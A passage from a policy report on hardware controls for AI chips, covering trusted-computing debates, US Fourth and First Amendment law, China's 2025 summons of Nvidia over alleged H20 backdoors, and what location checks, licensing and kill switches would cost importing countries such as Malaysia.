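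The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was more measured. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), its technologist Seth Schoen wrote that the designs did not inherently spy on anyone or stop people from running the programs they liked. He objected to attestation to outsiders. Some banks' websites required Microsoft's browser, and customers who used a different one got in by having it identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would end that workaround, and customers would lose much of their power to refuse the bank's choice of software. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen therefore proposed letting owners tell their computers to give false attestations, but the companies resisted.

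*TCPA rebuttal*, a reply from an author at IBM, treats trusted computing as a tool that people can use well or badly, and compares the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists might use it. This is a reasonable defence of the hardware, but it doesn't answer Schoen, who wanted to keep the hardware and change who had final control over it.

By 2015 Stallman had concluded that the security chips in PCs were not dangerous, because they had failed to restrict copying. He changed his mind in 2022. By then a newer version of the chips supported attestation to outsiders, and Google was letting phone apps check whether a phone ran an official copy of Android. Some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. The mass deletions Anderson feared have not happened through these chips, but phone users have lost choice, as Schoen predicted.

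Schoen's remedy, an owner override, could not work for export controls, because a smuggler would use it to make a chip in Shenzhen attest that it was in Singapore. A designer can limit what a location check reveals, but giving the owner the right to falsify the result would make the check useless. Anyone who considers that right essential will have to oppose even the mildest location check.

PC users normally owned their machines, but users of AI chips often rent them, which adds a complication the PC debate did not have. A newspaper renting chips from a cloud company it doesn't trust may want more attestation, to protect itself from the company.

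### What have the rights groups said about AI chips?

The organisations that fought Intel have said little about tracking AI chips. The EFF, the ACLU, CDT and Access Now, an international digital-rights group, do not appear to have published a position on the Chip Security Act. Their recent work on AI has mostly been about other issues. In June 2025 the ACLU (2025) urged senators to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Access Now signed a letter, published by Check My Ads, opposing a later federal bill that would override such laws.

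Outside pressure on Congress has come largely from supporters of the chip bills. In August 2026, the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House leaders to demand that they pass the bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). On the other side, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected mainly on security grounds but also raised privacy.

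Chipmakers invoke civil liberties against the bill, but the main civil-liberties organisations are not currently campaigning against it. Their silence does not mean they approve, as they may see a bill about companies' equipment in foreign data centres as a trade matter.

### What would the US Constitution protect?

The Huizenga amendment does not require the Commerce Department to cover chips inside the United States. If a later law did cover them, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would protect records of people's activity more strongly than it would protect a chip's location.

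The leading case on location records is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. People usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government needed a warrant for these records. People carry their phones with them, including to doctors and political meetings, so the records reveal much about their private lives. The location of a chip bolted into a data-center rack wouldn't reveal a person's movements in this way. The court also said it was not ruling on collection for foreign affairs or national security, the grounds a government would most likely give for tracking chips.

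In an older case with more similar facts, *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents arranged for a seller to hide a radio beeper in a can of chemicals before the buyer collected it. The Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in the sale, but held that the agents needed a warrant to monitor the beeper inside a private house. By that reasoning, a factory-installed tracker might be lawful in itself, but the government would need a warrant to use it on a machine in someone's home. The operator of a commercial data centre would have a weaker claim to that protection.

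A cloud company could argue that it should have a chance to ask a neutral official to review a government demand for its customer list before it complies. The Supreme Court accepted that argument from hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a Los Angeles rule that required them to show police their guest registers on demand. But that right belonged to the hotels rather than their guests, and a cloud company that wanted to please the government could hand over its list willingly. Its customers would then have to persuade a court to extend *Carpenter* to them. They would have a good argument if the records were detailed and automatic and people could hardly avoid creating them, since those features mattered in that case. A dissident group could also cite *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court protected a civil-rights organisation's membership list because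 exposed members had faced reprisals.

Legal protection is strongest for the contents of people's work. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails stored with an internet provider. The argument for protecting private prompts or an unpublished model is similar. *Chipping Away at the Boundaries of Privacy* (Dery and Fox, 2000) connected Intel's serial number with an erosion of privacy expectations under the Fourth Amendment. The worry applies to chip controls too, because courts consider what privacy people reasonably expect, and people used to inspection may expect less.

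Usage licensing would also raise free-speech questions, on which court rulings are mixed. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption programs was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did.

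A rule that chips need a licence to run would probably get that easier test, because it is about a machine's function. A licence that depended on the political content of a model's output would be much harder to defend. A rule against training models above a certain size falls between the two, and the code cases don't settle whether training is speech.

### Users outside the United States

Almost none of this protects the people current proposals would affect. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2020, in a case about conditions on AIDS funding, it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Malaysian university therefore could not object under either amendment if the Commerce Department recorded every chip the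 university used. An American company renting the chips next to the university's would keep its constitutional rights, although courts apply those rights less strictly abroad.

Foreign users would have to rely on their own laws. A German researcher has rights under European data-protection law if a record names her, though probably not if it only locates her university's data centre. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. A person in a country without such laws or courts would have little recourse against either government.

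Supporters often cite the bill's limit to exports as evidence of restraint. That limit can reassure Americans, but it also means the United States would try out the controls on people in other countries, who can't challenge them in its courts on these grounds.

### Will the controls stay out of ordinary computers?

Supporters also point out that the proposals exclude consumer hardware. The bill's current text does so, and a separate June 2026 chip amendment published by the House Rules Committee exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The technical proposals also began with data-centre hardware. CNAS (2024) suggested a security module for high-performance data-centre AI chips. If Congress keeps the exclusion, these laws will not require private individuals' computers to report to anyone.

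The range of chips covered has changed before. The first version of the bill, in a text from the House Select Committee on China, identified chips by their export classification, and OODA Loop's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* read it as covering high-end gaming cards. That reading was plausible because export controls had by then spread to certain consumer graphics chips, as CNAS (2024) noted. Ball describes how the export controls grew in about two years from a narrow list for China into a worldwide framework. Coverage has also narrowed, since the Trump administration dropped that framework in May 2025 and a later version of the bill added the exclusion for consumer products.

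The line between exempt and controlled chips will become harder to maintain as ordinary computers improve. Ball estimated in 2025 that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If all of that saving came from using fewer chips, a task that needed 1,000 data-centre chips in 2025 would need 100 in 2026 and only one by 2028. An exemption based on how a company markets a chip does not account for this change.

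How much it matters depends on what the control is for. The present bill is meant to keep China from amassing computing power, and a few powerful home computers don't threaten that goal. Congress would have a reason to extend tracking to gaming cards only if smugglers began buying them in bulk. A control meant to stop people misusing a particular dangerous capability is different, because that capability will eventually run on a home computer. Regulators would then have to either stop relying on hardware to prevent the misuse or put the control in everyone's computer. Regulators using Ball's scheme for inspecting computations would face that choice within a few years.

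Public anger might prevent the second option, as it did with Intel, since home users far outnumber neoclouds and most of them vote. But Microsoft has required the newer version of the trusted-computing chip for Windows 11 since 2021, and no boycott stopped it. Most PC owners got the chip with a new computer, without being asked if they wanted it.

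## Why did Chinese regulators summon Nvidia, and how sound was their complaint?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. The regulator had grounds to worry about what US law might make Nvidia build into later chips, but it doesn't appear to have published any evidence that the H20 itself could be tracked or switched off. Beijing has since kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington would let China buy, probably more because of its policy of promoting Chinese chips than because it fears a kill switch.

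### July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of the H100, to comply with US export rules, and had sold it in China since late 2023. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the US wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Chinese regulators found this "insulting", according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Within a week, according to Notebookcheck, the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s on security grounds, using informal instructions known as "window guidance".

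On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned on the social-media app WeChat that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacture. These would let the maker turn on a camera or microphone by sending a signal. Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'* adds that the ministry worried about remote-maintenance functions, which hackers could exploit if companies managed them badly. The mention of cameras and microphones suggests that officials were thinking more of phones and laptops than of data-centre chips. The ministry advised organisations that handle classified information to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

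Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. American and Chinese trade negotiators then met in Stockholm, and the CAC summoned Nvidia within days of those talks.

### What the CAC alleged

The CAC's statement was only a few sentences long. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had recently been found to have "serious security issues". It also said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

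The CAC did not name the experts. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) questioned who they were and reported no known confirmation of their supposed revelation. The same day, *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state media outlet CGTN, strongly hinted at who they were by presenting the CAC's claims alongside a bill from Senator Tom Cotton and Foster's remark that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking them.

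| The CAC's claim | Probable basis | How far the basis supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips have serious security issues | None given | Not at all |
| US lawmakers want exported chips to be trackable | The bills in Congress | Fully, though Congress had passed neither |
| Tracking technology is mature | Foster's remark | Fairly well, for what Nvidia could build |
| Remote-shutdown technology is mature | Foster's licensing proposal and the 2024 CNAS report | Partly, since the foundations exist but a finished system doesn't |

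Only the first claim is about a flaw in chips that China had bought. The others are about what Congress wanted and what Nvidia could do. The claim about tracking is well supported, since engineers have demonstrated location checks on the H100. But the CAC's statement did not distinguish between a chip that could support a control if given new software and a chip that already contains one.

The CAC did not support its complaint about the H20 with the kind of detail it gave in another accusation the next day. According to Risky Business' *Risky Bulletin*, it joined China's computer-emergency team in accusing US intelligence agencies of hacking a major military enterprise in 2022. They gave a date, a method of entry and a count of more than 300 compromised systems, although they withheld the details of the software flaw.

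Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). David Reber's blog post followed on 5 August, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the company issued a Chinese version of the denial the next day. Nvidia could offer little more than its own assurances, because it is hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden circuit.

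### The laws and the Micron precedent

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies the article in each that lets officials summon a company, and all three articles apply when officials discover a significant risk. The Data Security Law fits best, because its article covers "relevant organizations or individuals". The Cybersecurity Law's article covers network operators, and a company that sells chips to a data centre doesn't obviously operate the network. The Personal Information Protection Law was an even odder choice, since the CAC did not say whose personal information was in danger.

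The summons itself carried no penalty, but under the Cybersecurity Law as it then stood, a company that refused to fix a security defect could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review, in which officials from 13 ministries and agencies can take part, was a far greater threat to Nvidia.

The CAC reviewed Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in 2023. It opened the review on 31 March and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and some removed Micron chips they already had. Private companies could still buy from Micron, but many became very cautious about dealing with it, and its Chinese revenue suffered significantly. The damage was serious enough that the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority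 leader raised it directly with the Chinese government.

So Nvidia could have lost much more than its government customers if there had been a formal finding against it. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a review or used the term. Geopolitechs thought that Nvidia still had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, but that a review would remain likely if the US kept pushing location verification.

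### The case in the state media

A WeChat account run by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary asking how it could trust Nvidia. Meng Fanzhe, one of the newspaper's commentary editors, wrote the piece, which came with a chatty video, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Headlines around the world soon attributed it to the People's Daily itself, but China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it never ran in the newspaper. A commentary in the printed paper would have signalled the leadership's settled view. Meng's post was official enough to frighten Nvidia, but its informality let the leadership step back from it later.

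Meng wanted Nvidia to supply "convincing security proofs" (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*). Experts consulted by the state-owned China Daily were more careful, warning that the risks would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's business "if validated" (Ma, 2025, *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*).

The nearest thing to a technical case appeared on 10 August in Yuyuantiantian's *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), an article from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. It describes several ways to build a backdoor into an H20:

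- A circuit in the chip's power-management module could cut the power, or push the voltage to an unstable level, once the chip had run for a set time or reached a set temperature.
- The firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation at start-up, and refuse to run or run slowly if the answer was wrong.
- An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, could carry an instruction that activated a hidden function.

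All of these are possible. The article also points out that Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a switch in that model would hurt hardly anyone else. But it reports no test of an actual chip, and its suggestion that the H20 could be set to shut down after 500 hours of use weakens its case. A chip running day and night would reach that limit in three weeks, and Chinese companies had owned H20s for more than a year and a half, so someone would have noticed. A timer set for five years would be much harder to rule out.

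Chinese owners could also block a hidden location check or stop command at the firewall. An expiring licence or a timer would work offline, but owners would soon notice the licence because they would have to keep renewing it. Nvidia's software updates are the most realistic danger, since Chinese engineers can't inspect everything the software does.

The article ends by criticizing the H20 as slow and wasteful. It puts the chip's efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. Even if these criticisms are right, they don't concern security, and they make the article read like advice to buy something else.

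### Security, bargaining or Chinese chips?

There is better evidence that the CAC's security worry was sincere than its own statement suggests. The first version of the Chip Security Act, still current in July 2025, might have led the Commerce Department to require off switches even in lawfully exported chips. George Chen, an analyst at the consultancy The Asia Group, reported in *For Nvidia* (2025) that sources close to the CAC were concerned the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips remotely. A Chinese official could have reached the same concern by reading the bill, without finding any fault in the H20. An American official would probably have reacted the same way to a Chinese bill about chips in the United States.

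Chen leaned towards a political explanation. He thought Beijing was sending a signal to a domestic audience and showing Washington that it could refuse to buy. The timing, so soon after the Stockholm talks, fits this. However, Chen assumed that China was letting sales continue while it asked its questions, and he expected demand for the H20 to stay strong. If the Financial Times had the sequence right, the CAC had already told the largest buyers to stop ordering before the talks began. Bargaining also doesn't explain why Beijing held up most H200s at the border after President Trump agreed to their sale that December. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, so if Beijing had complained in order to get better chips, it would presumably have let them in.

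Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of the record. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes public funds, tax incentives and pressure on AI companies to buy domestic processors. The CAC acted on the H20 with the planning agency and the industry ministry, which are responsible for economic policy. Fudzilla relayed a quotation from a source close to the regulators, who said that Lutnick's speech "gives the coalition one more reason to intensify its efforts" to promote Chinese chips. That remark makes it hard to believe that engineers' findings about the H20 prompted the regulators to act.

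Still, this motive and the security worry are hard to separate. A country that buys all its AI chips from a rival can lose them to an export ban as easily as to a kill switch, and building its own protects it against both. The notices sent to Chinese companies that summer suggest that officials had both motives. They discouraged H20 purchases in general but were especially firm about government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Officials who cared only about Chinese chipmakers' revenue would have had little reason to single out that work.

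### What happened to the sales

Washington loosened its controls on the H200 in January 2026 and by May had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each purchase also needed the consent of China's planning agency, which was slow to give it. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what their American licences were said to allow. Chinese regulators wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

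By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, attributes the delay in import approval to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology and doesn't mention backdoors. It also cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, to train AI models, while steering the companies to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

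The distinction between training and answering questions from the public makes more sense as industrial policy than as a security measure, because Chinese chips lag furthest behind in training. A kill switch would be at least as dangerous in a chip training China's next leading model as in one answering the public's questions. The limit on the number of chips could serve either purpose, since it protects Chinese chipmakers and caps how much computing an American order could stop.

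Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. They would hardly have placed those orders if they expected Washington to disable Nvidia's products. But a company can sensibly accept a risk that its government can't, because the government has to plan for the possibility that every company's chips fail on the same day.

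Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason.

Nvidia lost nearly all of its licensed sales of data-centre chips to unpublished guidance and withheld permits, which left it with no finding to dispute. A formal review could hardly have reduced those sales further.

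### What a bill can cost

The CAC quoted the Chip Security Act against Nvidia less than three months after Huizenga introduced it, before any congressional committee had voted on it or any engineer had changed a chip. Reber's warning that controls would destroy trust in American technology had therefore started to come true in one country before any controls existed.

This episode is limited evidence of how buyers react to built-in controls. China was already looking for reasons to buy fewer American chips, and the bill gave it a more presentable one than offense at Lutnick's remarks. Nobody knows how many H20s Nvidia would have sold without the bill. The controls are also aimed at China, so its reaction is a poor guide to how buyers elsewhere, such as a bank in Brazil, would respond.

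Events after the bill was revised are more discouraging for its sponsors. Huizenga's softer text of June 2026 should have removed much of the CAC's complaint, but Beijing doesn't seem to have acknowledged the change, and the H200s stayed in Hong Kong. Either the bill had never mattered much to Chinese officials, or the amendment did not restore the trust lost over the first draft.

The CAC does not seem to have responded publicly to Nvidia's tracking rule of 30 November either, although the rule was only days old in early December. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, but over the new American curbs on renting chips remotely. If the CAC returns to the subject, it will have a stronger case on tracking than it had in 2025, because Nvidia made software that can locate its chips compulsory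 for some customers sixteen months after denying that anyone had remote access to them. But Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip, so the half of the complaint about remote shutdown is no better supported than before.

### China's own controls

The Chinese government claims powers over technology at home that it condemns when the United States claims them. The Cybersecurity Law that the CAC cited against Nvidia also requires network operators in China to give technical support to the police and the state-security agencies. A separate 2017 law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. In a September 2025 article for a magazine run by the CAC, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused certain countries of suppressing China's technology industry and called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*).

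Western governments have restricted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei largely because of what the Chinese state could make the company do. CSIS's *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* says analysts believe Huawei could use lawful-interception features to secretly access phone networks it helped build. It also repeats still unproven allegations that Chinese operatives hid tiny backdoors in circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company.

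The CAC's best argument about Nvidia is the same as the one made about Huawei. A foreign supplier has the technical means to interfere with its products, and its government may order it to. Neither argument depends on proof that a backdoor exists, and China's hypocrisy doesn't make its version wrong. The United States differs from China in how such an order would come about. Nvidia could fight one in court, and the Chinese government learned of the proposed mandate by reading a public bill. But the June 2026 text would exempt the new rules from most ordinary legal challenges, which would reduce that US advantage.

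## What do other importing countries stand to lose?

An importing country that accepts location checks gives up some information and a little authority. It gives up more if it accepts usage licensing or remote disabling, because it loses the ability to keep running its existing chips after a dispute with Washington.

Malaysia, Singapore, India, the Gulf states and the members of the EU aren't US adversaries. Most expect to keep buying American chips, but they worry about how much will come to depend on them. A hospital may use AI to read scans, a bank to catch fraud, a ministry to process tax returns and an army to plan its supplies. If all four rent computing from the same cloud company, one decision made abroad could interrupt all of them.

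### What sovereignty means in this dispute

People use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things. Legal authority is the right to make rules for a machine and to judge disputes about it. Practical control is the ability to make the machine run or stop. Freedom from coercion means that no other government can extract a concession by threatening to interfere.

A country can have one of these without the others. Suppose a Malaysian hospital's chips need a new licence every month from an authority in Washington, which refuses to renew it. A Malaysian court could order the renewal, and the order might be valid in Malaysia, but the court couldn't produce the signature that the chips check for. Coercion doesn't require a refusal, because Malaysian officials who expected one might make concessions in a trade negotiation before anybody mentioned chips.

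| Mechanism | Legal authority | Practical control | Freedom from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Foreign officials can check machines on another state's soil | Unchanged | Slightly weaker, because a failed check may cost the country future chips |
| Metering and workload checks | Foreign officials may learn what companies and ministries compute | Unchanged | Weaker if the readings expose secrets |
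| Usage licensing | A foreign authority decides who may compute | Passes to whoever signs the licences | Much weaker, especially if licences are short |
| Remote disable | A foreign authority decides who must stop | Lost when the command arrives | Weakest, because a threat can take effect at once |

The first row is a particular problem for armed forces, because a defence ministry may not want anyone to know where its data centre is.

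For most other users, the important difference is that built-in controls could affect chips a country already has, while an export ban now stops only future shipments. Chinese companies kept training models with Nvidia A100 chips they had bought before Washington restricted them in October 2022. Such a buyer may lose repairs and software updates, so its chips become less useful over the years, but its government has time to find another supplier or settle the quarrel. If the chips needed 30-day licences to run, the government would have at most a month to do either.

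### Which countries have chips to lose?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu ask three questions about a country's AI computing: whose territory the data centre is on, which country's company runs it, and which country's company supplied the chips. A country can have data centres on its own territory and still rely on foreign companies to run them and supply the chips. Outside China, nearly every country depends on American companies for the chips.

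In June 2025, The New York Times published data from the Oxford University researchers showing that 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI and more than 150 had none. American and Chinese companies operated over 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. These figures cover rentable cloud computing, so they are a poor guide to private clusters and government supercomputers, and companies have built a great deal since. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers distinguished a "Compute North", whose chips suit training advanced models, from a "Compute South", whose chips are better for running finished ones.

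Built-in controls would hardly worsen the position of a country with no AI data centres. It already relies on foreign cloud companies, which can close an account without any switch in the chip. A country whose data centres belong to American companies has a little more protection, since it can at least apply its own laws to the building and staff. Countries where local companies run chips on local soil have the most to lose, because Washington can't currently stop those machines. India, France and the United Arab Emirates have all invested in building such capacity.

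### Disabled machines and withdrawn services

People who fear a kill switch often cite several cases together, although the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses in Taiwan to print the most advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable those machines remotely if China invaded. Bloomberg did not name its sources and the companies declined to comment, so the remote shutoff is credible but unconfirmed. TSMC's dependence on outside help is better established. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

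In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that tracking equipment showed some of them in Chechnya, where the thieves found that the harvesters had been locked remotely. Modern tractors can be tracked and locked, but this account came from an unnamed contact, who also said the thieves seemed to be looking for a way around the lock.

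Taiwan and the Ukrainian dealer would both have reasons to want these switches, which can disable a machine after someone has seized it. But the same command would also stop a harvester that its owner was still using.

In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and Europeans began asking whether Washington could also use a rumoured kill switch to ground the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but he pointed to the software used for planning missions. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the jet was not remote-controlled. Nobody has published evidence that they were wrong. But foreign F-35s depend on American spare parts, software updates and data about enemy defences. An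 air force that lost this support could still fly its jets at first, but they would become less effective and harder to maintain.

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the ICC as a whole, though it acknowledged a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Khan did lose the service after the sanctions, but Microsoft did not cut off the court. It is still unclear how much of the decision was Microsoft's and how much was the court's.

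India had a similar experience in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, and the company lost access to its email even though India had not sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

In the most relevant case, in June 2026, Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Commerce Department issued an order on national security grounds. Users in Europe were among those affected, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has reason to welcome the dispute, but it quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who said the episode "underlines the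 need for Europe's technological sovereignty". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the European Commission's warning that such controls should not discriminate. The interruption was brief, but Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that it increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

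Khan, Nayara and Anthropic's European customers all lost an online service without anyone using a switch in the hardware. These cases are the best argument for a country to own its chips, although a supporter of chip controls could also conclude from them that importing countries are already exposed and that one more control would make little difference. A government that ran a downloadable model on chips in its own capital could have kept using it despite an order like the one to Anthropic. Usage licensing or a remote switch would remove that protection, but a location check would not.

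### The remote-access rule

A BIS rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 extended the agency's reach over foreign data centres without adding anything to the chips. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips to China. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

Under the part of the rule that applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company would therefore count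 as Chinese.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would reach the threshold, and that is a small part of a modern AI data centre. If an operator runs several sites as a connected whole, their totals are added together, so spreading the chips across those sites doesn't avoid the rule.

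The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. Suppose a company in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it wants to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers this change of use, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

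The other main part singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports from them or impose further licence requirements.

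This is a large claim of legal authority. Washington is telling a company in Johor which tenants it may accept on its own machines, even though the tenancy may be lawful there. But the rule gives the United States no practical control over those machines. If the company ignored it, the chips would keep working, and the main penalty would be losing future supplies. Usage licensing would let Washington enforce the same rule directly by refusing to renew the chips' licences.

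The exemption for American companies also makes it harder for a country to become less dependent. If Malaysia wants a local cloud company to serve its ministries, that company's suppliers need a US licence, while a nearby American competitor can rely on the exemption. Nvidia's tracking rule also exempts American companies. Washington can punish those companies more easily, but both policies make it harder for a country to improve its position on the second of the Oxford researchers' questions.

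### How governments and companies have responded

Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rule, which he said would give investors "clear direction" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve them, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

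Johari did resist in one respect, saying he wanted names and shipping documents before acting. He said the United States had given Malaysia no evidence that tenants in its data centres had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse." Malaysia is also considering a law that would let its own government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law would keep more of the legal authority in Malaysia, but it would not necessarily mean less surveillance of tenants.

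Investors reacted before the rule existed. On 13 November, with the Megaspeed scandal already in the news, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). After the rule came out, a former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen", though this was a forecast from one unnamed source. But the bankers' remark shows how a country can suffer from American policy without anyone switching off a chip, or even refusing a licence.

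Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it can help American officials make checks in Singapore and will act against companies that use the country to evade those controls (Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Inspections on those terms take place with the host government's knowledge and under its law, whereas a ping from a landmark server bypasses that government because it requires neither.

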